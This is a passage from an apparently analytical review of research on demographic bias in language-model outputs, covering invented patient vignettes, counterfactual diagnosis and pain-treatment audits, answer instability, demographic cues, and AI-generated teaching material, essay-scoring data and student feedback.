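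These results differ greatly from those for invented workers, among whom Black people were almost absent. But the medians partly reflect the choice of diseases. Several on the list are strongly associated with Black patients, including sarcoidosis, lupus and high blood pressure, and a list with more diseases like cystic fibrosis would give a lower figure. The median of +44 therefore describes only these 18 conditions, not medicine in general.

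### What the reasoning contained

Docking and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which is open to inspection, for a random sample of 20 vignettes. When the model chose a patient's race or gender, its reasoning included associations between the disease and a group, with phrases such as "more prevalent in", but no figures. The researchers suggest that reasoning may make stereotyping worse, because the model generates the association each time before it picks a patient.

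The phrase is also consistent with the confusion between rates and shares. A disease can be "more prevalent in Black people", meaning that a higher proportion of Black people have it, even if most of its patients are White. A model that responds to this higher prevalence by describing a Black patient all 1,000 times will produce the pattern in the table even if its medical facts are correct.

This is still only a plausible account. Twenty vignettes from one model are a small sample, and a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what caused its output, as it was when Claude judged job applicants. Comparing the same model's vignettes with reasoning on and off would be a better test.

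### Is this worse than GPT-4?

Docking and colleagues report that GPT-4's median misrepresentation of Black patients was +15 points, using data that Zack and colleagues had published earlier. The newer models' figures are two to three times as large, but the comparison is uncertain because nobody ran the three models side by side with identical prompts.

Docking and colleagues argue that this difference should favour the newer models, since naming the United States should bring their patients closer to American statistics. But Zack and colleagues had already tried naming the country, and GPT-4's patients stayed much the same. (Naming Canada or Norway gave more White patients for most diseases, although Canada is more diverse than the United States.) So the extra words may not have helped the newer models, though they probably didn't cause the gap either.

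The models differ in many ways besides reasoning. o3-mini is small, and DeepSeek-R1 comes from another company and was trained on different data. The models also differ less in how many conditions they badly misrepresented than in their medians. GPT-4 exceeded the 20-point threshold in 12 of 18 conditions for race and 12 for gender, so o3-mini did slightly better on gender. The results are good evidence that better reasoning hadn't fixed the problem, but weaker evidence that it had made it worse.

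### Asking for the right proportions

Docking and colleagues suggest telling models to follow the epidemiological distribution. Xing and Gouliev (2026) had tried something close to this in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*. They told GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Llama 3.3 to assign race according to the real distribution for each disease and to avoid stereotypes. Each model generated 100 patients for each of ten diseases, and the racial shares differed significantly from the real ones for every model and disease.

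The chi-square statistic grows as the counts get further from those expected. It averaged 152 for GPT-4.1, the best of the five models, and 211 for Gemini, the worst. For comparison, a model that gave all 100 patients the same race would score 150 if that group made up 40% of real patients.

The published p-values for sarcoidosis are identical across all five models once we undo the correction for multiple tests. This would be very unlikely unless each model had made all 100 of its sarcoidosis patients the same race. Based on the earlier studies, that race was almost certainly Black.

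Writing patients one at a time makes a distribution hard to follow, as with requests for balanced stories. Xing and Gouliev had no comparison group without the instruction, so it may have helped a little, but it clearly wasn't enough.

Andrew and Montalbano (2025), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, tried to shift the demographic distribution of patients through conversation. They asked GPT-3.5 for ten exam-style vignettes on each of five inherited conditions, including sickle cell anaemia and cystic fibrosis. They then asked how common the condition was outside the group usually associated with it, and told the model to use its own answer in writing ten more vignettes ("given the above information"). They ran the experiment in March 2024 and again in May.

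| Condition | Associated group | First vignettes | After the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell anaemia | African American | 100% | 25% |
| Cystic fibrosis | White | 100% | 20% |
| Tay-Sachs disease | Ashkenazi Jewish | 100% | 15% |
| Beta-thalassaemia | Mediterranean | 100% | 0% |
| ALDH2 deficiency | East Asian | 100% | 90% |

The patients became more varied, but their demographics were not systematically closer to those of real patients. Among patients with cystic fibrosis, Hispanic patients replaced most of the White ones, probably because the model's answer had mentioned Hispanic patients.

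Andrew and Montalbano compare these percentages with disease rates within each group, which can't show how far off the percentages are. For sickle cell disease, their figures allow a rough estimate of African American patients' share of cases. The disease affects about 1 in 350 African American newborns and 1 in 2,070 newborns overall. If 12% of newborns were African American, they would account for about 71% of cases. The first vignettes therefore had too many African American patients and the later ones far too few.

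With 20 vignettes per cell, the exact percentages are uncertain. The follow-up question was also a strong hint, since a user who asks about other groups presumably wants to see them. GPT-3.5 seems to have replaced one kind of typical patient with another that better suited the conversation.

### Other countries

If models simply exaggerate true associations, they should also do so outside the United States. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked three Chinese models for 9,000 patients with high blood pressure, diabetes or hepatitis B. They kept the 8,289 patients who lived in China and had complete details, and compared them with national surveys. The patients' demographics differed from model to model.

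| Share of patients | National data | Qwen | Ernie | Baichuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority, high blood pressure | 10.3% | 20.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Ethnic minority, diabetes | 7.5% | 20.2% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Ethnic minority, hepatitis B | 11.6% | 27.0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Low education, diabetes | 45.5% | 14.9% | 84.1% | 27.0% |
| Low income, diabetes | 43.2% | 13.2% | 61.1% | 23.1% |

An average over the three models would hide most of this. Their minority shares for diabetes average about 7.4%, almost exactly the national figure, although one model's share was nearly three times that figure and another's was zero. Liu and colleagues found no significant ethnic bias for diabetes when they pooled the models.

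Each model's ethnic mix also changed fairly little from one disease to the next, which looks more like a general default than a stereotype about a particular disease. Liu and colleagues note that they did not see a link like GPT-4's between hepatitis B and Asian patients. However, three diseases are too few to be sure, and two of the models were light or fast versions that their makers have since replaced.

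About four-fifths of the patients Ernie portrayed were male for each of the three diseases, compared with 42% to 58% in the surveys. But when Liu and colleagues varied the patient's background in the NEJM Healer cases, Ernie's ranking of the top diagnosis changed significantly in only 5 of 19 cases, compared with 11 for each of the other two models. Together, the three models referred uninsured patients elsewhere 4.5 percentage points more often than insured patients, mainly because of Qwen.

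Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, did not even specify a disease. They had GPT-3.5 and a small GPT-4 model each play 250 patients from the UK and compared them with the 2021 census of England and Wales. Men made up 65% of the GPT-3.5 patients and 93% of the GPT-4 patients. All 500 patients were between 25 and 56 years old. The GPT-4 model used only nine full names, and 186 of its 250 patients were called John.

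Veenhuizen and O'Malley estimated ethnicity from names, but only for GPT-3.5, because there were too few names from the other model. Of the 250 patients, 74.4% were White British, the same share as in the census. But there were no Asian or Black patients, although these groups make up 12.7% of the population. An audit that checked only the largest group would have passed this model. The match is also less exact than it seems, because the published figures give no ethnicity for about 19 patients. Among the rest, about 80% were White British.

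Older people need more medical care, so a census isn't an ideal comparison for patients. The absence of anyone over 56 would probably look even worse if the models' patients were compared with people who see a doctor.

The studies suggest that models tend to portray a patient as a middle-aged man with a common name unless the prompt names a condition, in which case they tend to portray someone whose demographics fit that condition. In *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models*, all 40 plastic surgery patients were women, although the prompts didn't specify a gender.

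One solution is to set patients' demographics outside the model. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that takes each patient's name, age and gender from a simulator designed to match the UK population, then has GPT-4o fill in other details. The model can still repeat one answer across patients in the details it fills in. During development, GPT-4o gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy.

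### Newer models

No one appears to have published a count of the patients generated by a model released in 2026. Docking and colleagues published in May 2026, but the two models they studied date from early 2025. Only two of the 72 studies that Zouakia and colleagues reviewed used a model from the GPT-5 family.

Researchers have tested more recent models with prompts that state the patient's group. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 assessed dental X-rays, and changing the patient's stated race moved their confidence by about half a point or less on a 100-point scale. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) examined whether simulated psychiatric patients would together form a realistic population, but it also assigned their race, gender identity and income in advance. Neither study can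 show whom the models would portray if the prompt left the choice to them. Five models from 2024 and 2025 failed to follow explicit instructions, which is a reason to expect that the problem has persisted, but GPT-4's successors have changed a great deal in other ways, so this needs to be tested.

### Is a typical case a stereotype?

Docking and colleagues raise a more innocent explanation for their results, that models write prototypical cases instead of representative samples. Teachers often do the same, because students have to learn the classic picture of a disease before they can recognise departures from it. Someone who asks for one case of multiple sclerosis probably doesn't want a random draw from a hospital's records. On this view, showing a woman in every multiple sclerosis vignette serves a teaching purpose. Andrew and Montalbano, who are generally critical of the practice, accept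 that it makes sense for an American licensing exam to show sickle cell disease in African American patients.

They object to what students learn from seeing the same pairing repeatedly. They cite an analysis of an influential bank of exam questions, which found that 20% of the questions mentioned race or ethnicity and that it mattered to the answer in fewer than a tenth of those. Students notice such details and use them as shortcuts. A student who has learned to read "Black woman with a cough" as sarcoidosis will do well on the exam but may miss the disease in a White man. Zack and colleagues similarly argue that doctors could overestimate risk for Black women and underestimate it for everyone else.

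The teaching defence holds only if the portrayed patient is typical, and for some conditions the patient was not. A group's generated share can't exceed 100%, so if DeepSeek-R1 over-represented Black patients by 81 percentage points for a condition, their real share was at most 19%. For o3-mini's largest gap, the over-represented group's real share was at most 25%. In both cases, the model mostly portrayed patients from a group that makes up no more than a quarter of real patients with the condition. The gender results fit the defence better, because the models exaggerated a real majority.

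Even so, the choice of comparator depends on whether one accepts the defence. If a vignette is meant to show the classic case, the auditor should check whether its patient belongs to the largest group among real patients with the disease, and a set in which every patient does is acceptable. If a set of vignettes is meant to show students the patients they will meet, each group's share of the set should match its share of real patients with the disease.

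Some educators have a third goal, to provide practice with cases that doctors tend to miss. *Artificial Intelligence in Script Concordance Test Development*, a guide for people who write medical tests, recommends balanced groups and atypical presentations, such as women whose heart attacks have unusual symptoms. This approach would deliberately depart from prevalence. Andrew and Montalbano describe a related proposal to mention race more often, even when it is irrelevant, so that students stop treating it as a clue.

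The right comparison group changes again when vignettes test software that advises people whether to seek care. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* builds these vignettes from records of people who sought help, whatever their eventual diagnosis. But it warns that a random sample of real patients may leave out rare, dangerous conditions and include many similar cases of common ones.

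The teaching defence is reasonable for a single case if most real patients resemble the one in the vignette. For a collection, prevalence is a better starting point, and a teacher can then add unusual cases on purpose. But teachers usually ask for only a few vignettes at a time. In 29 of the studies that Zouakia and colleagues reviewed, the model produced ten or fewer texts. Each teacher who requests a sarcoidosis case may get a believable vignette about a Black woman and have no reason to object, while students across many schools see hardly anyone else with the disease.

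## Does a skewed set of invented patients predict unequal care?

An auditor who learns that GPT-4 made 90% of its invented heart failure patients male may conclude that the model will miss heart failure in women. If that were right, auditing would become much cheaper, because a thousand invented patients cost little and require no real records or expert diagnoses. A reasonable argument from probability theory also supports the conclusion.

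To invent a patient, a model has to choose a person to fit a disease. To diagnose one, it has to choose a disease to fit a person. If equal numbers of men and women seek care, Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(disease | woman) / P(disease | man) = P(woman | disease) / P(man | disease)

A doctor who believed that 90% of heart failure patients were men would think the disease nine times as likely in a man as in a woman before hearing any symptoms. Suppose her starting estimates are 9% for a man and 1% for a woman. Vague symptoms that are ten times as common with heart failure as without it would raise these to about 50% and 9%, so she could easily miss the disease in the woman. A scan result that is a thousand times as common with heart failure as without it would raise the starting estimates to about 99% and 91%, and she would diagnose both patients.

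A language model may make 90% of its invented patients male because it tends to write typical cases, yet draw on quite different associations when it reads a real patient's notes. To show that the skew predicts unequal care, researchers would have to measure both the mix of invented patients and the quality of diagnoses in the same model for many conditions, and find that women get the worst diagnoses in the conditions where the model invents too few of them. Finding a skewed mix and some unequal diagnoses in the same model wouldn't be enough, because they could occur in different conditions.

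### Both measures on the same model

*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, the study behind the 90% figure, comes closest to this. GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o each invented 15,000 patients across 15 conditions. GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of the conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o over-represented men in 11 conditions, by an average of 19 points, and over-represented women in the other four, by an average of 17 points.

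To test diagnosis, the researchers took 50 real hospital notes and made a male and a female version of each. They asked GPT-4o for the ten most likely diagnoses, 100 times per version, and checked how high the patient's actual diagnosis ranked. Gender made a significant difference in 11 of the 50 notes. The correct diagnosis ranked lower for the woman in eight and for the man in three.

The two results agree for heart attacks. GPT-4o made 93% of its heart attack patients male, compared with 61% of real ones, and in two heart attack notes it ranked the correct diagnosis lower when the patient was a woman. The differences were small (0.73 and 0.44 places). In the second note, the average rank was above 10 for both the male and female versions, which implies that GPT-4o usually left the correct diagnosis off its list.

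The two measures don't match for heart failure. The 90% figure is for GPT-4, but the researchers ran the diagnostic test only on GPT-4o, and heart failure isn't among the diagnoses in the 11 notes that differed, though cardiomyopathy, a heart muscle disease that can cause heart failure, is. The researchers don't report a correlation between the two measures across conditions, and 50 notes would leave only a few per condition to estimate one.

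The largest gap was for abdominal aortic aneurysm, which ranked about sixth for the man and ninth for the woman. These aneurysms are several times as common in men, so ranking them lower for a woman isn't necessarily bad reasoning, although it would still hurt a woman who had one. In four of the 11 notes, GPT-4o also ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for the woman, an error that doctors are known to make and that counting invented heart patients couldn't have revealed.

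Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, also took two related measurements on the same models. They wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex shouldn't affect the initial diagnosis. First they left out the sex and made four models guess it. Then they stated the sex and compared the models' five most likely diagnoses for a man and a woman. All four models always guessed male for cardiology cases and female for psychiatry cases.

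| Model | Guessed female | Distance from 50% (points) | Pairs with different diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 20 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 14 | 58% |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 11 | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 9 | 66% |

GPT-4o mini had the most skewed guesses and the most pairs with different diagnoses. But Claude, whose guesses were closest to even, had the second most, so there is no clear relationship across the four models. Tsintsiper and colleagues didn't test for a relationship across specialties. They also didn't compare two sets of answers about a patient of the same sex, so it is unclear how many of the differences were related to sex. For GPT-4o mini, the overlap between the men's and women's lists fell from 0.76 to 0.50 when the researchers raised the setting that makes answers more random, which suggests that much of the difference is due to chance.

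Earlier results also offer little evidence that a skewed set of invented patients predicts unequal care. Ernie, the Chinese model that made about four-fifths of its patients male, changed its diagnoses according to the patient's background in fewer cases than the two other models tested. Zack and colleagues found that GPT-4 invented an extremely skewed set of patients, but that no group consistently got worse diagnoses.

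### Three audits of care

Most recent audits are counterfactual audits, which change only the patient's race or sex. They don't ask models to invent patients, so they can't directly test whether a skewed set of invented patients predicts unequal care. They do show whether unequal care is as common as skewed sets of invented patients.

Unequal care was hard to find in an audit of pain treatment that covered more models than the other two audits discussed here. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) collected 58,080 responses from 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. The models rated a patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give opioids. The researchers used six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician, and compared responses for each of seven identities, such as a Black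 woman or an Asian man, with those for a White man. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

The pain ratings are strong evidence of near-equal treatment on this task. In the 50 clinician-written cases, no average difference was larger than 0.17 points. With a less strict correction, applied within each model, six differences were significant, and all favoured Black patients. For example, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned before answering, it offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

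The opioid decisions are less conclusive. Even with 50 cases, the data couldn't rule out differences between patient groups of up to about 16 percentage points in how often some models offered the drugs. About half of the model configurations offered an opioid to at least 95% of White men, so many of the cases may have been too clear-cut to show a difference. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. One model recommended the high dose for 6% of White men and another for 93%.

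Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* that models were biased, but their results don't really support this. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 286 published cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. Without correction for multiple comparisons, 14 of 288 comparisons were significant, which is about as many as we would expect by chance if race and sex made no difference.

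The differences were also small. In one of the largest, Gemini correctly diagnosed 28.9% of Hispanic women and 25.4% of White women. Ten of the 14 significant results came from a basic prompt, four from a prompt that told the model to repeat its diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results, and none from a prompt to think step by step. Horiuchi and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning may reduce bias, but the pattern could also be chance, because many of the comparisons reuse the same answers and false positives can easily cluster under one prompt. The cases had also been online for years, and a model that has memorized the published answer is less likely to rely on the patient's race.

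The third audit found large differences, but only in ambiguous cases. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ten mostly older models 1,152 short cases. Half described unmistakable anorexia, and the models diagnosed it almost 100% of the time whoever the patient was. The other half described vaguer symptoms that could also suggest depression, which the models diagnosed in 25% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients. After adjustment for the other characteristics, the odds of a depression diagnosis were about six times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and almost ten times as high for Latine patients.

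We would expect this contrast from the heart failure arithmetic, since assumptions about a group matter most when the symptoms don't settle the diagnosis. But the direction of the differences only partly fits the stereotype of anorexia as a disease of affluent White girls. The models diagnosed it more often in White patients (25%) than in Black (16%) or Latine ones (7%), and more often in richer patients than in poorer ones. However, they diagnosed it most often in Asian patients (46%), and more often in men (30%) than in women (17.5%). If these models also invent anorexia patients who are mostly women, which the study didn't test, an auditor who counted those patients would wrongly predict that the models diagnose anorexia more often in women.

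One result makes the size of these gaps suspect. In 720 responses about White women with ambiguous symptoms, no model diagnosed depression, although White men received that diagnosis about half the time. The ten models agreed only moderately on ambiguous cases overall, so their unanimity here is odd. McCalla and colleagues say that the symptoms were identical within each matched pair, but the main analysis pools all the pairs, so it would be worth checking that the symptoms were also identical across the groups as a whole.

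### How often do answers change anyway?

Many audits report a flip rate, which is how often a decision changes when the patient's group changes. But models also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this by running 16 clinical cases through a model ten times each. On average, 8.7% of decisions differed between any two runs of the same case. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution about controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

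This noise baseline has to be measured on the model under audit, with the audit's settings. Turning off random sampling eliminated the noise in three of four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but a model they accessed through a company's service still changed some of its answers.

A flip rate of 9% could therefore be entirely noise. It would be just as wrong to conclude that a flip rate no higher than the baseline shows fairness. Suppose a model orders a test for a woman with probability p₁ and for an otherwise identical man with probability p₂. If we run each version once, the chance that the decisions differ is:

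p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) = average noise baseline + (p₁ − p₂)²

The noise baseline for each version is 2p(1 − p), the chance that two runs of that version disagree. If the model orders the test for 50% of women and 60% of men, the average baseline is 49% and the flip rate is 50%. The ten-point gap in care raises the flip rate only one point above the baseline, which an audit would almost certainly miss.

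The gap is much easier to see if the auditor records the direction of each change. In this example, the man gets the test and the woman doesn't in 30% of pairs, while the reverse happens in 20%. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend a statistical test that compares these two numbers. It can still miss opposite effects that cancel out across cases, as when a model favours men in cardiology and women in psychiatry.

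The pain audit used both approaches. Changing the patient's identity altered answers more often than repeating the same prompt did, but only by a median of half a percentage point. Young and Matthews also measured the direction and size of each difference, so their conclusion doesn't depend on that comparison.

### Names, labels and dialect

The way an audit signals a patient's race can reverse its result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts in which users asked for health, salary or legal advice. A typical health prompt described unexplained weight loss and asked whether to see a doctor. They signalled that the user was Black or White through a first name, a label such as "Black male", earlier conversations with people from that group, or African American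 English.

They tested three models on the three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations, at least one signal suggested that the model favoured Black users while another suggested that it favoured White users, and the difference was too large to be chance. An audit with a single signal would have differed from the majority of signals on the direction of racial bias in 32% of cases, and on the direction of gender bias in 23%.

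One reason is that models often don't connect a signal with a group. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit label, 9% to 36% of the time from names, depending on the list, and less than 2% of the time from earlier conversations. An audit that finds no effect of names may therefore show only that the model didn't associate the names with race.

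Demographic signals also carry other information. OLMo 2, a small open model, never inferred that a user was Black from African American English, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. It was probably responding to the wording itself. That could still disadvantage people who write that way, but an auditor shouldn't expect the same result for a Black patient whose doctor writes the notes in standard English.

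A single name can skew an audit's results. In the pain audit, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's when the prompts used names. Young and Matthews had used two names for each group, and almost all of the difference came from one of the White men, Greg Baker. The other, Todd Walsh, got much the same ratings as everyone else. If they had used only Greg Baker's name for White men, they might have reported a bias against White men.

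### When a count might predict care

The inference from skewed invented patients to unequal care is most plausible when nobody tells the model the patient's demographics. A woman who types "I have chest pain" into a chatbot may not mention her gender, and a model that assumes she is a man could give advice that suits a man better. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) set a patient's gender by editing the model's internal activity instead of the prompt, and the rank of the correct diagnosis shifted much as it did when the prompt stated the gender. This suggests that an unstated assumption could affect a diagnosis, although the gender comparison used only one case.

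It is less clear how often models make such an assumption unprompted. When Tsintsiper and colleagues let their four models decline to guess a patient's sex, the models declined in 58% to 100% of cases. A better test would give a model the same symptoms for a man, a woman and a patient of unstated gender, and check whether its answer for the last resembles its answer for the man. Comparing that result with the gender of the patients the model invents would show whether the same default affects both.

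Hospital notes usually state the patient's sex, so the sex a model assumes by default matters less there. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 studies published up to 2024 and found that GPT-type models showed bias mainly when they generated text, including patient cases, and less when they made predictions about patients. Of the 24 studies, 22 found some kind of bias, but Omar and colleagues warn that researchers are less likely to publish negative results.

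A skewed set of invented patients is therefore a reason to test a model's diagnoses, and it can suggest where to start, such as with heart attacks in women. It doesn't show that care is unequal or how large a gap would be. A balanced set isn't evidence of equal care either, because a developer can balance the patients a model invents without changing how it diagnoses anyone.

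## Who appears in AI-written teaching and testing material?

Teachers use models to write lesson plans, word problems and reading passages. Many of these contain invented people, so an auditor can count how often each demographic group appears. A count can't test the fairness of two other educational uses. Testing organisations use models to generate imitation student essays, which train software to score real ones. The test there should be whether the software scores every group accurately. Teachers also ask models for feedback or advice about a real student. The right test for this use is a counterfactual audit, because the model doesn't choose the student's race.

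### People in lessons and exam questions

No one appears to have published counts of the race of people in word problems or reading passages written by recent models. The closest evidence comes from the 2023 classroom stories, where Shieh and colleagues found mostly female students in those from every model except ChatGPT 4, and from the English exercises that Lum and colleagues checked only for gender.

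There are reasons to expect a skew. *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* (2026), a study of AI-personalised maths tasks, notes that models learn from existing maths problems. Analyses of textbooks have found cultural bias in the names, gender roles and activities in such problems. It is unclear whether models copy, exaggerate or reverse these patterns, since audits of other kinds of text have found all three.

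Researchers have studied the content of AI-written lesson plans more than the people who appear in them. *Civic Education in the Age of AI* (Trust, Maloy and colleagues, 2025) examined 310 plans that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot wrote for eighth-grade civics in Massachusetts. According to Education Week (2025), 27% of Gemini's lessons and 23% of Copilot's had some multicultural content, almost all of it in lessons on standards about diverse groups. The percentages therefore partly reflect the Massachusetts curriculum and would probably be lower in a state whose standards mention fewer groups.

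Personalisation can also make counts misleading. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) examined how the roles and traits in children's stories change with the gender of the child they are written for. If girls and boys receive different stories, a count across all of them could look balanced even though no child sees a balanced set.

Many more studies have examined generated material in health education, but few check who appears in it. Zouakia and colleagues report that only four of the 72 studies in their review tested for bias statistically. One of those four actually tested whether a dataset was realistic, for example in how age, vital signs and diagnosis varied together. The other three are the audits of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three Chinese models covered in the earlier discussion of invented patients. They also mention a study that found few Indigenous or LGBTQIA+ people in geriatric cases generated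 by five AI platforms.

Experts usually judged the material by reading it, and in 22 of the studies they or other evaluators assessed ten or fewer texts. That may be enough to find medical errors, because a single wrong drug dose is an error, but it is rarely enough to find a skewed distribution of demographic groups.

Suppose half of the real patients with a disease are women, but a model writes 70% of its patients as women. A reviewer who checks ten of the model's vignettes would typically find seven women. That wouldn't be convincing evidence of a skew, because a model that matched the real patients would produce seven or more women in 17% of such sets. To reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, at least nine of the ten patients would have to be the same gender. The skewed model would produce such a set only 15% of the time, so the reviewer would miss the problem in about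 six reviews out of seven.

Small groups are even harder to check. If 12% of patients should be Black, a model that matched that rate exactly would still produce no Black patients in 28% of sets of ten vignettes. The reviewer would need 24 vignettes to bring that chance below 5%.

A reviewer can spot an extreme pattern in ten vignettes, such as every sarcoidosis patient being Black, but only if all ten come from the same prompt. If the vignettes cover ten different diseases, the reviewer sees only one patient with each, and each patient may be plausible on their own.

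### When a question mentions race

A count also depends on how often the writer mentions race at all. Exam writers generally try to leave out details that don't help answer the question. Under that rule, a medical question would mention race only when it affects the diagnosis or treatment. But most mentions of race in the question bank that Andrew and Montalbano cite had no bearing on the answer.

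Following the rule strictly would turn every mention of race into a clue for students. It would also distort counts of patients by race, because the only patients with a stated race would be those with diseases linked to a particular group, and even a carefully written exam would look full of stereotypes. Mentioning race in every question would remove the clue and make counting easy, but it could suggest that race is always medically relevant.

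Auditors often ask the model to state the race of each patient it invents. Comparing those patients with the ones in human-written exams would therefore also reflect different conventions for stating race. School word problems seldom state a character's race, so an auditor has only the character's name, such as Maria, as evidence.

### Essays for training a scoring system

Automated scoring systems learn from essays that people have scored. If few of those essays come from a particular group, the system may score that group's writing less accurately. In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, a study from the American testing organisation ETS, Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) tried to make up for such shortages with generated essays.

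The researchers started with 12,875 essays by students in grades 6 to 12, scored from 1 to 6. White students had written 46% of them, Hispanic students 27%, Black students 17% and Asian students 4%, and the rest came from a combined "Others" group. In each request, the researchers showed GPT-4 or GPT-4o five essays with the same score by students from one group, without naming the group. They told the model to guess the writers' race and then write new essays that matched the originals in style and score. After 4,800 requests to each model, they had about 5,000 usable essays from GPT-4 and 5,500 from GPT-4o.

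When guessing race, GPT-4 most often chose Asian and GPT-4o most often chose White. The right comparison for these guesses is an even split, because the researchers showed the models all five groups equally often, so a model that always guessed correctly would have named each group a fifth of the time. The guesses were skewed by that standard, since GPT-4 almost never chose "Others". Badola and colleagues instead compare the guesses with the racial mix of the source essays, and correctly conclude that the two don't closely match.

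The models guessed race correctly for about a third of the usable essays. A model that ignored the examples would have been right about a fifth of the time, so the writing contained some information about race. The researchers also trained a small classifier to predict race from an essay. It was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 44% for always guessing White.

A classifier could guess a student's race better than chance from an essay's length or quality, even if racial groups don't have their own writing styles. Essays by Asian students averaged 463 words and a score of 3.2, while those by Black students averaged 366 words and a score of 2.6. These gaps may reflect differences in schooling. Using examples with the same score removed score as a clue for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but others could remain, such as signs that English isn't the writer's first language. The guesses could also come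 from the models' stereotypes about how different groups write.

The guesses are labels for the supposed writers of essays on topics such as driverless cars and the exploration of Venus. They don't show who appears in the essays, so they also don't measure demographic representation.

### Did the generated essays make scoring fairer?

Badola and colleagues then trained a small scoring model on the original essays alone and on four larger sets that added generated essays for every group except White students. They separated the essays for which the model had guessed the race correctly from the others.

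They measured accuracy with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the system's scores with human ones and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. To measure bias, they subtracted the average human score from the average machine score and divided the result by the standard deviation of the scores. A positive number means the system's scores were too high on average.

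| Generated essays added | Agreement with human scores | Overall generosity | Range across groups | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.826 | 0.15 | 0.14 to 0.17 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, race guessed correctly | 0.826 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, race guessed wrongly | 0.829 | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o, race guessed correctly | 0.825 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 | 0.07 |
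| GPT-4o, race guessed wrongly | 0.833 | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.06 | 0.06 |

Agreement barely changed. The system's scoring became much less generous for every group, which Badola and colleagues describe as reducing bias. But the original system had scored all the groups too high by similar amounts, and the gap between them didn't shrink. It roughly doubled with GPT-4o's essays. Scores for White students also became more accurate on average, although the researchers had added no essays for them. The generated essays seem to have corrected a general tendency to score too high, not a difference in how the system treated racial groups.

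Even the larger gaps could be due to chance. The validation set contained only 98 essays by Asian students, and the researchers used the same set to choose the best version of each scoring model.

The experiment also gives no reason to think that guessing race helped. For both models, adding the essays with wrong guesses produced better agreement than adding those with correct guesses. This isn't a fair comparison either, because more than twice as many of the added essays had wrong guesses as had correct ones. To find out whether the guess matters, the researchers would need sets of equal size and another set of essays written without any mention of race.

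### Feedback on real students' work

There is more evidence that models change their feedback when a prompt states the student's race, though most of it comes from older models. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models for comments on 600 eighth-grade essays. They repeated each request, adding a sentence such as "The student is White", and compared the words in the comments.

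Comments on the same essays used words such as "powerful", "excellent" and "experience" more often for Black students, and mentioned evidence, claims and unclear sentences more often for White students. Hispanic students received more advice about formal English. Tan and colleagues compare this with a known pattern among human teachers, who sometimes praise minority students more and criticise them less for fear of seeming racist. A student who is never told that her argument lacks evidence gets less help improving it.

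The size of the effect is hard to judge. The 20 words most typical of comments for Black students made up about 1% of the counted words when the prompt gave no race and 2.9% when it said the student was Black. Tan and colleagues chose those words because they were more common in those same comments for Black students, which exaggerates the increase. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than stated race. Tan and colleagues also didn't test whether the different comments affected students' learning.

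Differences in educational plans could matter more. In an appendix to *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, a paper on automated scoring, Hardy (2026) tested a Khan Academy tool that drafts the legally binding plans American schools write for children in special education. Every request described a third-grader who was struggling in maths and good at sports, and only the stated race changed. The table shows how often some recommendations appeared in the 69 plans, which date from July 2024.

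| Recommendation | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-group or one-to-one teaching | 28% | 43% | 81% |
| Tutoring by someone other than the teacher | 4% | 0% | 29% |
| Timers to keep the student on task | 48% | 4% | 10% |
| Consistent routines | 60% | 30% | 5% |

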